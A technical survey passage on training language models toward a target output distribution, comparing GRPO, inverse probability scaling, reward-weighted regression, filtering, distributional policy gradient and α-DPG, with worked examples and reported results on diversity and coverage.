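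d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ,

where the advantage a is the outcome's reward minus the policy's average reward.

Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's current probability, because the policy learns about an outcome only when it produces it. Suppose two correct outcomes have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and a wrong one has 0.4. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct outcomes have an advantage of 0.4. The more common one gets an update of 0.16 and the rarer one an update of 0.08. The odds between them widen even though their rewards are equal, which makes the difference between their next updates larger still.

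Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they call collapse inevitable and describe the growth of the odds as exponential. Growth would be exponential only if the updates stayed the same size, but advantages shrink toward zero as wrong outcomes disappear. GRPO offsets part of this shrinkage by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. When 99% of samples are correct, this turns an advantage of 0.01 into about 0.1.

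The paper also states that the equation holds regardless of KL regularization, but its derivation contains no KL term. Adding the KL penalty replaces each reward with a penalized reward, which falls as an outcome's probability rises relative to its probability under the reference model. This pulls the policy back toward the target, though only very weakly at β = 0.001. The two accounts of collapse are therefore compatible. The target determines where KL-regularized training would eventually settle, and the feedback loop can dominate when the penalty is weak or absent.

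Real training adds sampling noise. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) studied GRPO with β = 0 on a small artificial task with three correct outputs. Even when all outputs started with equal probability, whichever correct one appeared more often in early samples came to dominate. Once an answer becomes rare, it is unlikely to recover, because the update can't reinforce an answer that isn't sampled. An answer with probability 0.001 has only a 1.6% chance of appearing in a batch of 16 samples. This could explain why some runs in the 1-or-2 experiment ended on the answer that was less likely under the original model.

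### Inverse probability scaling

Since the trouble comes from multiplying by an outcome's probability, Sinha and colleagues divide by it. Inverse probability scaling (IPS) replaces r(o) with r(o)/p(o) and treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. In the simplified model, the score of outcome i then changes at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ · R,

where R is the sum of the rewards of all outcomes. An outcome with more than its share of probability loses ground, and one with less gains. Movement stops when pᵢ = rᵢ/R, the literally proportional distribution described earlier. If no reward is negative and at least one is positive, training converges to this distribution from any starting point.

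The right-hand side of the equation equals R times the gap between the target share and the current share. Up to the factor R, it is also the gradient that lowers the forward KL from the policy's outcomes to that target. So IPS is a form of distributional policy gradient that uses the plain reward as its unnormalized target and has no reference model.

The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates p(o) as the frequency of o in a group of samples. Suppose 12 of 16 samples reach correct answer X, 3 reach correct answer Y and 1 is wrong. If a correct answer has a reward of 1, each X sample gets a scaled reward of 16/12, or 1.33, and each Y sample gets 16/3, or 5.33. The total for each answer is then 16, however often it appeared. If the reward for Y were 0.5, its total would be 8. GRPO then processes the scaled rewards as usual. To prevent extreme values, the method treats any frequency below a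 floor ε as ε.

The main language-model test used HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid solutions that a program can list in full. The solver might propose causal graphs that fit some observations, block structures that match a view from above, or logical formulas that fit part of a truth table. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on 39 to 50 puzzles of each kind, with a reward of 1 for any valid solution, then measured what share of the valid solutions the trained model found.

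| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gaps are far larger than the variation across five seeds. FlowRL recovered no more than GRPO on two of the three tasks, even though it is a distribution-matching method. The size of IPS-GRPO's gain depends on the settings. Its 43.9% for causal graphs is the best of 15 combinations of group size and floor, and the others range from 17.6% to 42.2%. The lowest result, barely more than GRPO's, came with groups of four. Larger groups helped at first, but recovery then rose and fell without a clear trend.

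A smaller experiment used a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO almost always ended at the endpoint with more paths. IPS-GRPO kept visiting both endpoints but settled on a few of the available paths to each. A language model trained with IPS-GRPO could similarly keep several final answers but lose most of its ways of reasoning toward each one.

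Sinha and colleagues also report finding many more high-reward molecules than REINVENT, for instance 1,580 against 418 at the stricter threshold of one task. They replaced REINVENT's learning algorithm with IPS-GRPO but didn't include plain GRPO in this comparison, so some of the gain may come from switching to GRPO itself. The figures aren't comparable with MARA's, because the two studies designed molecules against different proteins and combined the parts of the reward differently.

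### What each remedy assumes

With a checker that returns 1 or 0, the target in both remedies is an even spread over everything correct, but MARA spreads probability over whole responses and IPS over distinct outcomes. An answer with a thousand acceptable phrasings therefore gets a thousand times the probability of an answer with one phrasing under MARA's target, whereas the two are equally likely under IPS's. IPS needs a program that recognizes when two responses reach the same outcome, which is easy for numbers and hard for stories. MARA needs only the reference probabilities that KL-regularized training already computes.

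MARA depends instead on a good threshold. The threshold is obvious when a checker grades the outputs, but for open-ended writing somebody has to decide where "good" begins. Using a percentile of the batch avoids choosing a fixed number, but it promotes the best of a poor batch as if they were good. IPS has no threshold. Because its target is literally proportional to reward, however, rewards can't be negative or have an arbitrary zero point, and poor outcomes keep a substantial share of the probability.

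Counting fails when outcomes rarely repeat. *MIPS* (Sandhu, Sinha and Liu, 2026) measured this failure on grids where the policy's exact distribution could be computed. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the policy matches the target perfectly and at most 0.69. With 64 possible outcomes and groups of 512, IPS-GRPO's divergence was 0.0005. With 4,096 outcomes and groups of 64, it was 0.54, close to GRPO's 0.57. On a molecule task, 50,000 samples from the model trained with IPS-GRPO contained only 17 distinct molecules on average.

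Their alternative, Marginal Inverse Probability Scaling (MIPS), trains a second model to estimate how likely a path is, given the outcome it reached. Dividing the path's probability under the policy by this estimate gives the outcome's probability without any counting. MIPS scored 0.005 on the grid with 4,096 outcomes and produced about 45,800 distinct molecules in 50,000 samples. The average molecule scored 4.47, compared with 6.54 for the single molecule that GRPO typically repeated. This gap illustrates how often sampling in strict proportion to reward produces mediocre outcomes. Sandhu and colleagues didn't test language models. For a math problem, the second model would have to predict an entire chain of reasoning from the final answer.

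Another option is to count near neighbors instead of exact repeats. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) turns each outcome into a vector and divides its reward by the density of sampled outcomes around it. In a navigation task with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO put all its probability on one region, while this method gave each region between 23.6% and 25.8%. The developer has to choose how close two outcomes must be to count as neighbors. The method reduces to plain GRPO if that distance is so small that every outcome looks unique, or so large that all outcomes look alike.

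Like MARA, the method of Lochab and colleagues aims for an even spread over correct responses, but it gives extra weight to those the current policy makes unlikely and uses no anchor or KL penalty. On five mathematics benchmarks and three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, its average pass@64 was 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points higher than GRPO's. Pass@1 fell by 2 points on the smallest model and hardly changed on the others. But the best competing method for each model came within a point of the same pass@64, and none of those methods specifies how to divide probability among correct answers.

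All of these methods favor rare responses that score well, so they also magnify scoring errors. If a checker wrongly accepts an unusual answer, the method gives that answer extra weight because it is rare. *MS-TTRL* (2026), which trains models on problems without known solutions, applies inverse probability scaling only to answers it has already classified as correct, since scaling uncertain candidates would amplify the noise in its verification.

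## How can a model be trained toward the target by reweighting samples?

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples. If the examples were samples from the target distribution, imitating them would lower forward KL. With E_p for an average over samples from the target p,

KL(p‖π) = E_p[log p(y)] − E_p[log π(y)].

Only the second term depends on the policy, so the gradient of the divergence is −E_p[∇log π(y)]. Ordinary supervised training follows the same gradient when it raises the log-probability of dataset examples.

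The difficulty is getting samples from the target. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) restate a textbook solution, rejection sampling. This method draws a response from the reference model and keeps it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The kept responses are exact samples from the target. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, every A and B is kept, along with 37% of the Cs and about one D in 3,000. Overall, 86% of the samples are kept, but only because the reference model already writes A or B 80% of the time. When good responses are rare and β is low, rejection sampling rejects nearly every response it draws.

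The alternative is to keep all the samples and weight each one in the training loss. The right weight depends on which model produced the samples.

### Reward-weighted regression

If the samples come from the reference model, the weight is simply exp(r(y)/β), because p(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z and therefore

E_p[∇log π(y)] = (1/Z) · E_ref[exp(r(y)/β) · ∇log π(y)].

Here E_ref is an average over the reference model's responses. For a single prompt, Z only changes the step size. Training consists of drawing responses from the reference model, scoring them, and fine-tuning on them with these weights. Suppose 100 draws give 50 As, 30 Bs, 15 Cs and 5 Ds. At β = 0.1, a C counts 0.37 times as much as an A or a B, and a D counts 0.0003 times as much. The weighted totals are 50, 30, 5.5 and 0.002. Dividing them by their sum gives the target probabilities, 0.585, 0.351, 0.065 and 0.00002.

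This method is called reward-weighted regression. Peters and Schaal (2007) developed it in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* to find motor commands that move a robot arm's hand along a given path. They used expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure, to alternate between turning the rewards into weights that sum to one and fitting the policy to the weighted actions. Their policy was a normal distribution around a predicted command, so the fit was a weighted least-squares regression, hence the name.

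Peters and Schaal wanted to maximize expected reward, not match a distribution. They exponentiated the rewards because the procedure requires positive weights. They let training adjust the steepness of the exponential because this sped up learning, by a factor of four in a small example. In distribution matching, the steepness is 1/β and determines the target, so adjusting it for speed would change what the model is supposed to learn. Their policy was also a normal distribution, which has only one peak, so it could not have kept two distinct solutions under either objective.

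### Filtering as weights of 0 and 1

Many developers use a simpler version in which they sample responses, discard the bad ones and fine-tune on the rest, so every response has a weight of 1 or 0. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known form, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning). RAFT draws several responses per prompt from the current model and keeps those with the highest reward, usually the correct ones. An earlier method, STaR, takes the model's most probable response to each problem, shows the model the answer when a problem is too hard, and restarts from the original pretrained model in every round.

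With a checker that returns 1 or 0, filtering is the limit of reward-weighted regression as β approaches zero. Dividing all the weights by exp(1/β) gives correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of exp(−1/β), which goes to zero as β does. The target is then the reference model restricted to correct responses. With graded rewards, the result depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 1.0, A and B get probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. With a threshold of 0.9, A, B and C get 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158, and C's lower reward no longer affects its probability.

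Anil and colleagues show that any such acceptance rule has a target of the usual form, with β times the logarithm of a response's chance of acceptance in place of its reward. For example, if the rule keeps the best of N samples and ties never occur, a response y is accepted with probability F^(N−1), where F is the share of reference responses that score lower than y. The resulting target depends only on how responses rank, and it makes no response more than N times as likely as it was under the reference model. They also describe a filter for molecules that keeps one copy of each valid structure in a batch. This has much the same effect as the inverse probability scaling of Sinha and colleagues, because common structures lose their advantage.

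In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that one round of exact filtering maximizes a first-order estimate of the improvement within a limited distance of the old policy. The distance is the χ² divergence, the average of (π_new/π_old − 1)² over the old policy's choices, and the data determine the limit. When the policy makes only one decision, the relative gain in the success rate equals this divergence, and both equal the variance of the success rates across the old policy's choices divided by the square of their mean. If a model passes an exact checker 80% of the time, the formula gives 0.16/0.64 = 0.25, and a 25% gain raises the pass rate from 0.8 to 1.

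Filtering improves the policy far less when judgments of success are noisy. In Russo's example, two equally common choices succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and filtering raises the overall success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. The filter works as intended, but it keeps each choice in proportion to its success rate, so its target is almost identical to the starting policy. A stricter criterion for success would move the policy further, though Russo warns that such a criterion may no longer match the real objective.

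Filtering can also shift attention between prompts. If a model gets ten attempts at each of two problems and solves one nine times and the other once, the easy problem supplies nine of the ten training examples. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out this bias toward easier prompts. Averaging over the correct responses to each prompt separately removes it. With fresh samples, the average gradient for a prompt is then ∇log s, where s is the model's chance of solving it, and

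log s = −[(1 − s) + (1 − s)²/2 + (1 − s)³/3 + …].

Since (1 − s)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, raising log s improves pass@k for every k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this connection. Its method achieved higher pass@k at every k tested than PKPO, which optimizes pass@k directly for a chosen k. It also consistently achieved higher pass@1 than the plain policy gradient, which optimizes pass@1.

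### Why repeated rounds drift toward maximization

The target stays fixed only while the samples keep coming from the reference model. Developers often draw each batch from the latest model instead, because it produces more good responses. Each exact round of reward-weighted regression then multiplies the latest distribution by exp(r/β), so after n rounds

π_n(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(n · r(y)/β).

The effective temperature has fallen from β to β/n, as it does when the reference model changes during the training of Kimi K1.5 and K2. The table shows the effect on the four responses, with β = 1 in every round.

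| Rounds | Effective temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.522 | 0.313 | 0.142 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.546 | 0.328 | 0.121 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.585 | 0.351 | 0.065 | 0.00002 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.619 | 0.372 | 0.009 | almost 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.00001 | almost 0 |

If a developer chose β = 1 to keep C at 14%, C would fall below 1% after 30 rounds. Restarting from the original weights each round, as STaR does, doesn't prevent this, because the samples still come from the latest model.

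*Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves the formula for image generators and shows that if a single output has the highest reward, the model ends up producing only that output. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, as A and B do, exact rounds preserve the odds between them.

*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) proved that repeated rounds of reweighting and training lead to the highest expected reward. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, showed that for single choices weighted by the reward itself, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best reward grows only with log(1/ε). This convergence helps if the goal is to maximize reward, but it means that repeated rounds eventually move the policy away from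 any target distribution that gives probability to lower-scoring responses.

Filtering with an exact checker should not cause this drift. Brun and Sun's formula for k rounds is the initial policy times the reward to the power k. A reward of 1 or 0 is the same at every power, so after one exact round, further rounds change nothing.

Real training runs behave differently. Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with four responses per prompt. RAFT++, a version of RAFT that corrects for slightly outdated samples, reached an average accuracy of 56.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for GRPO. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but its entropy fell quickly and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues say this loss of entropy limited exploration, although some loss is harmless because it comes from removing wrong answers. Their accuracy figures are averages over single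 answers, so they don't measure how much coverage remained.

Part of the explanation may be that training takes small steps instead of fitting each batch exactly. If the developer draws new samples after each step and pools the correct ones from all prompts, the average step is the gradient of the plain success rate. Filtering in small steps is then reward maximization, and the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe makes A gain on B although both pass the filter. Continued training on one filtered batch would eventually restore their ratio of 5 to 3, but with new samples each gain carries over into the next batch.

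The simplest way to keep the target fixed is to sample only from the reference model, but this fails if the reference model rarely produces a good response. Fan and colleagues instead keep sampling from the latest model and add a penalty for moving away from the original one. They measure the movement by Wasserstein distance because KL takes a lot of computation for their image generators. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers such generators, calls this kind of regularization essential once the model trains on its own samples.

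A developer can also plan the drift by choosing a final temperature β and approaching it in rounds, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *Discrete Tilt Matching*. Each round multiplies the distribution by exp(h · r), and training stops when the values of h add up to 1/β. In the table above, reaching a temperature of 0.1 would take ten rounds. They argue that trying to reach the final temperature in one round usually fails, because the weights vary so much that a few samples dominate and the model collapses onto them.

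They applied the method to a diffusion language model, which starts with a fully masked text and gradually fills in the tokens. Computing the probability of a complete response is impractical for such models, and weighted training doesn't require it. They first tested a small model that finds paths through a maze, with a higher reward for paths that stay away from the center. Steps of h = 2.5, with a correction that reduces noise in the updates, preserved many different paths. With steps of 7.5, or without the correction, most outputs were nearly identical. All versions used the same amount of computing power.

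Chen and colleagues then trained LLaDA-8B on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 16.8% to 81.3%, compared with 70.7% for SPG, the strongest reinforcement learning baseline. Most puzzles that the original model solved needed only addition and subtraction. Its accuracy on puzzles that need multiplication or division was 1.95%, which the weighted method raised to 2.78% and SPG reduced to zero. This is weak evidence that weighted training can preserve a rare skill, because the gain is less than one percentage point. The standard evaluation also takes only the model's top answer to each puzzle, so it measures whether the model can solve different kinds of puzzle, not how much its answers to the same puzzle vary.

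### Distributional policy gradient

Planning the number of rounds is unnecessary if the weights take account of the model that produced the samples. Write P(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) for the unnormalized target and q for the model that produced the samples, which researchers call the proposal. Then

Z · E_p[∇log π(y)] = E_q[(P(y)/q(y)) · ∇log π(y)].

This holds for any proposal that gives some probability to everything the target allows. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) introduced this update as distributional policy gradient. When the proposal q is the reference model, P/q equals exp(r/β), and the update is the same as in reward-weighted regression. When q is the latest policy, the two updates differ. The table compares them at β = 0.1 for a policy that has become too narrow.

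| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Target | 0.585 | 0.351 | 0.065 | 0.00002 |
| Weight exp(r/β), relative to A | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.0003 |
| Policy after an exact fit | 0.933 | 0.052 | 0.015 | almost 0 |
| Weight P/q, divided by Z | 0.65 | 7.02 | 1.61 | 0.002 |
| Policy after an exact fit | 0.585 | 0.351 | 0.065 | 0.00002 |

Reward-weighted regression gives A and B equal weight because their rewards are equal, so it doesn't correct the shortage of B. Distributional policy gradient counts each B about eleven times as much as an A, and an exact fit to the weighted samples returns the policy to the target. Once the policy matches the target, P/q equals Z for every response and the average update is zero. But B makes up only one sample in 20 in the table, so a small batch may contain no B, or its update may depend heavily on one or two.

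Parshakova and colleagues first used the changing policy as the proposal, but training had difficulty converging. They then kept the proposal fixed and replaced it only when the policy had improved, which worked much better. Khalifa and colleagues adapted this version to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

1. Start with the policy and the proposal as copies of the reference model.
2. Draw a batch of responses from the proposal.
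3. For each response, move the policy's parameters in the direction of ∇log π(y), by an amount proportional to P(y)/q(y).
4. Estimate Z as the average of P(y)/q(y) over the samples.
5. Use this estimate to compute the forward KL from the target to the policy and from the target to the proposal.
6. If the policy is closer to the target, make it the new proposal. Then return to step 2.

Step 5 needs no samples from the target, because

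KL(p‖π) = −log Z + (1/Z) · E_q[(P(y)/q(y)) · log(P(y)/π(y))].

Changing the proposal doesn't change the target, because the denominator of the weight changes with it. With many prompts, dividing by the estimate of Z(x) also keeps high-reward prompts from far outweighing low-reward ones. At β = 0.1, a prompt on which every response scores 1 has a Z(x) about 22,000 times as large as one on which every response scores 0.

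Parshakova and colleagues tested distributional policy gradient on strings of 30 random bits that had to contain a fixed pattern. Rejection sampling can draw true samples from this target, so they could compare the method with ordinary supervised training on those samples. Average cross-entropy on test data, which measures how well a model predicts new strings, was at most 2% worse with distributional policy gradient than with supervised training.

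Khalifa and colleagues compared distributional policy gradient with reward maximization on 17 tasks, such as making GPT-2 include a certain word or write in a very positive tone. In 10,000 samples from the positive-tone task, a policy trained to maximize the average of P(y) wrote one sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism, every time. PPO with a KL penalty wrote the same sentence 4,418 times and another one 3,560 times. The samples listed for distributional policy gradient each occurred once.

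The first policy's behavior fits its objective, because always writing the text with the highest P gives the highest average P. PPO's collapse, however, came from the training and not from the target. PPO's ideal solution contains positive texts in their reference proportions, and no single sentence makes up 44% of GPT-2's positive writing. Across the 17 tasks, PPO scored slightly higher on the requirement but had less varied output and less stable training. Distributional policy gradient was still improving after 30,000 steps and still wrote some texts that missed the requirement.

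### Requirements on the whole output distribution

Some requirements, such as having women as the subjects of half of all generated biographies, concern the outputs as a group. Khalifa and colleagues describe each requirement with a feature φ(y), for instance 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 if not, and a desired average for that feature. Among all distributions with the desired averages, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. When no feature has to be present or absent in every text, it has the form

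P(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …).

To find the numbers λ, one draws many texts from the reference model, weights each by the exponential factor, computes the weighted average of every feature, and adjusts λ until these averages are close to the desired ones. Distributional policy gradient then trains a policy toward P. The case where every text must meet a requirement is simpler, because P is then the reference model with the failing texts removed, as in filtering.

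In a 2020 experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women only 7.4% of the time. With one yes-or-no feature, we can calculate λ by hand. Moving from 7.4% to 50% requires raising the odds from 0.08 to 1, so each biography of a woman needs 12.5 times its original weight, and λ = log 12.5 ≈ 2.5. The sum of the λφ terms corresponds to r/β in the usual target. Once λ is known, reward maximization with a KL penalty could also be used to train toward this target. Khalifa and colleagues contributed a way to find the score that produces the desired share.

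| Requirement | Desired | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions at once: science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

All the shares moved in the right direction, but the large increases fell short. The odds of a biography being about a woman rose about sevenfold instead of 12.5-fold. The target itself may account for some of this gap. Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting λ when the squared error fell below 0.01, so with a single requirement the target could miss by up to 10 percentage points. As few as 40% of the biographies in the target could have been about women, and the policy's share was below 40%.

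They also combined the two kinds of requirement, requiring every biography to be about someone in a given profession and half to be about women. Sports came closest to the profession target, with 92.9% of biographies about people in sports and 31.9% about women. Science was hardest, probably because only 1.2% of the original model's biographies were about scientists. Training raised that share to 74.7%, with 28.8% of biographies about women.

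Bobrin, Zhdanov and Dylov (2026), in *Fenchel Tilting*, extend the idea from fixed requirements to preferences about the whole distribution, such as a high average reward among the worst 20% of outputs. The value of one output then depends on what else the model produces, so there is no fixed reward at the start. They first use stored samples from the original model to solve for the target and compute a weight for each sample. They then freeze the weights and train the model once on the weighted samples, which rules out drift. On image and molecule generators, this method was 10 to 20 times faster than earlier fine-tuning methods.

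## What does the choice of divergence change?

Distributional policy gradient lowers forward KL, while KL-regularized reward maximization lowers reverse KL. Both divergences are zero only when the policy equals the target distribution, so the choice between them matters only when the network can't represent the target or training stops before the policy matches it. Researchers disagree about how much of the variety lost in training is due to this choice.

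### One formula for many divergences

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, derive a single policy gradient for a whole family of divergences. An f-divergence averages a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, over the target:

D_f(π‖p) = Σ p(y) · f(π(y)/p(y)).

Setting f(t) = −log t gives forward KL, and f(t) = t · log t gives reverse KL. Differentiating term by term gives

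∇D_f(π‖p) = E[f′(π(y)/p(y)) · ∇log π(y)],

where E is an average over the policy's own responses. This is an ordinary policy gradient with −f′(π/p) in place of the reward. Go and colleagues call that quantity a pseudo-reward and the method f-DPG. Switching to another divergence means changing one line of code.

The table applies the formula to the policy that had become too narrow in the worked example, where p/π is 7.02 for B and 0.002 for D. The formulas omit constants that don't affect the average gradient, so that each pseudo-reward is zero when the policy and target agree.

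| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | B, written too rarely | D, written too often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π − 1 | 6.02 | −1.00 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) | 1.95 | −6.23 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(½ + ½ · p/π) | 1.39 | −0.69 |
| Total variation | ½ if p > π, otherwise −½ | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Under forward KL, the bonus for a response that the model produces too rarely has no upper limit, but the penalty for a response that the target makes unlikely never exceeds 1. Reverse KL has no limit on that penalty, and its bonus grows only with the logarithm of p/π, the ratio of the target's probability to the model's. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint. Its penalty never exceeds 0.69 and its bonus also grows logarithmically, so a single sample is unlikely to dominate an update. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and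 its pseudo-reward does not depend on the size of the mismatch.

### Results with GPT-2

Go and colleagues tested these four divergences on thirteen tasks, mostly with the smallest GPT-2 model and texts of 40 tokens. In one task, the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a text was positive, with β = 0.1. The reverse KL version produced the most positive texts and came closest to the target in reverse KL, but it did not reduce the other three divergences. Its samples also shared more phrases with one another, as measured by Self-BLEU (0.70, against 0.62 to 0.65 for the other versions). But they were more fluent, which fits a policy that has kept only the most likely part of its target.

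Forward KL did worst when the model had to include a given word, such as "amazing" or "Wikileaks". The original model used these words rarely, at rates from 1 in 1,000 texts down to 8 in a million. After training with forward KL, 45% of texts contained the required word, compared with 60% to 66% for the other divergences. Forward KL training also ended with a higher forward KL than the alternatives. Go and colleagues suspect noise, because a rare sample with a huge p/π can dominate a batch. Larger batches reduced the noise but didn't close the gap. The four versions showed no significant difference in diversity on this task.

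The Jensen–Shannon divergence balanced reward and diversity well in every comparison that Go and colleagues summarized. On the positive-text task, the divergences ranked in the same order up to the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. These findings come from short texts and models far smaller than those that developers now train to reason.

### α-DPG: from forward KL to plain reward

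Kruszewski and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models in December 2025. Their target distribution is the one exact filtering produces, with incorrect answers removed and correct ones kept in their original proportions.

Reverse KL to this target is infinite for any ordinary language model. Dymetman explains that such a model always gives some probability to wrong answers, while the target gives them none. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore use α-divergences, which approach forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. The pseudo-reward is

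[(p/π)^(1−α) − 1] / (1 − α).

The α-DPG method drops the constant 1/(1 − α) and caps extreme values. It estimates each problem's normalizer from the four responses it already samples. Using 128 samples for the estimate gave no clear advantage.

Suppose only A and B pass the checker, so the target is 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B. The current policy is again the narrow one, with 0.90 for A and 0.05 for B. The table shows (p/π)^(1−α), which is zero for the incorrect responses C and D at every α below 1.

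| α | A | B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 7.50 | 10.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 2.74 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 1.3 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.002 |

At α = 0.999, a correct answer receives a reward of about 1 however rare it is, and a wrong one receives 0, so the method becomes reward maximization without a KL penalty.

A formula in the paper's appendix explains this limit. Let m be the policy's chance of answering correctly and π₊ its distribution among correct answers. Then

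D_α(π‖p) = (1 − m^α) / (α(1 − α)) + m^α · D_α(π₊‖p).

The first term measures how much probability the policy gives to wrong answers, and the second measures how unevenly it divides the rest among correct ones. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit while the second stays bounded, so accuracy outweighs variety. For example, a prompt might have two correct answers with equal target shares and one wrong answer. A varied policy gives each of the three about a third of its probability. A narrow policy is right 90% of the time but gives the same correct answer in 89% of all samples. With α near 0, the varied policy has the lower divergence, 0.42 against 1.67. At α = 0.9, the narrow policy has the lower divergence, 1.78 against 3.47.

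### The Lean results

Kruszewski and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean. They kept 200 of about 10,000 problems for testing and trained for 200 steps with 512 proofs each. The GRPO baseline had no KL penalty. They also ran GRPO with a strong penalty (β = 0.1), with a bonus for unlikely correct proofs, and with a reward for optimizing pass@k directly. The last two columns give the entropy of the models' choices of tactics (commands that transform a goal) and premises (established theorems that a proof uses).

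| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Tactics | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 86.5% | 2.81 | 4.14 |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% | 1.64 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% | 2.67 | 3.94 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 2.13 | 3.23 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% | 2.84 | 4.27 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 2.65 | 3.87 |
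| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 2.34 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 1.57 | 2.54 |

As α rises, accuracy increases fairly smoothly, while coverage and the variety of tactics and premises fall. On one test problem, the model trained with GRPO wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. Training with GRPO, or with α-DPG at α = 0.999, made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but the trained models failed in 256 attempts to solve some other problems that the original model could solve. At α = 0.25, and with the strong KL penalty, only three problems went from solvable to unsolved, though fewer became easy.

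The test set has 200 problems, so each counts for half a percentage point. On coverage, α = 0.25 leads GRPO by 15 problems, but it leads the strong KL penalty by only three and pass@k training by only two. Its pass@1 is also only 1.3 points higher than the strong penalty's. At the higher-accuracy end, the bonus for unlikely proofs does about as well as α = 0.9. The evidence that α-DPG beats plain GRPO on coverage is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it beats simpler remedies.

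None of these policies is close to its target. The original model solved 173 of the 200 problems at least once in 256 attempts. A policy that matched the filtered target would solve those 173 on nearly every attempt, for a pass@1 of at least 86.5%, but the policy trained with α = 0.25 reached only 62.0%. Some of the variety at low α may remain simply because the policy has moved less from the original model.

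### Is reverse KL to blame, or the target?

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the diversity loss comes from the divergence, not the target. When a network can't represent the filtered target, minimizing reverse KL makes it drop some of the correct answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) likewise argues that FlowRL remains prone to collapse because it still minimizes reverse KL.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the familiar contrast between mode-seeking and mass-covering arises only when the model is restricted. With a single bell curve and a target with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it across both. A model that can set the probability of every outcome separately recovers both peaks with either KL. They expect language models to resemble this flexible case, so when a well-trained model lacks variety, they look for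 the cause in the target, where the odds of different outputs depend on the rewards, the reference model and β.

Whether a language model is flexible enough to match its target distribution depends on the task. Any modern model can represent an even split between the answers 1 and 2. But to sample from the filtered target for a hard theorem, a model must adjust each token's probability by the chance that the proof will succeed after that token. Estimating those chances accurately requires predicting which approaches will work before the proof is finished. It is therefore plausible that models are flexible enough for simple choices but not for Lean proofs.

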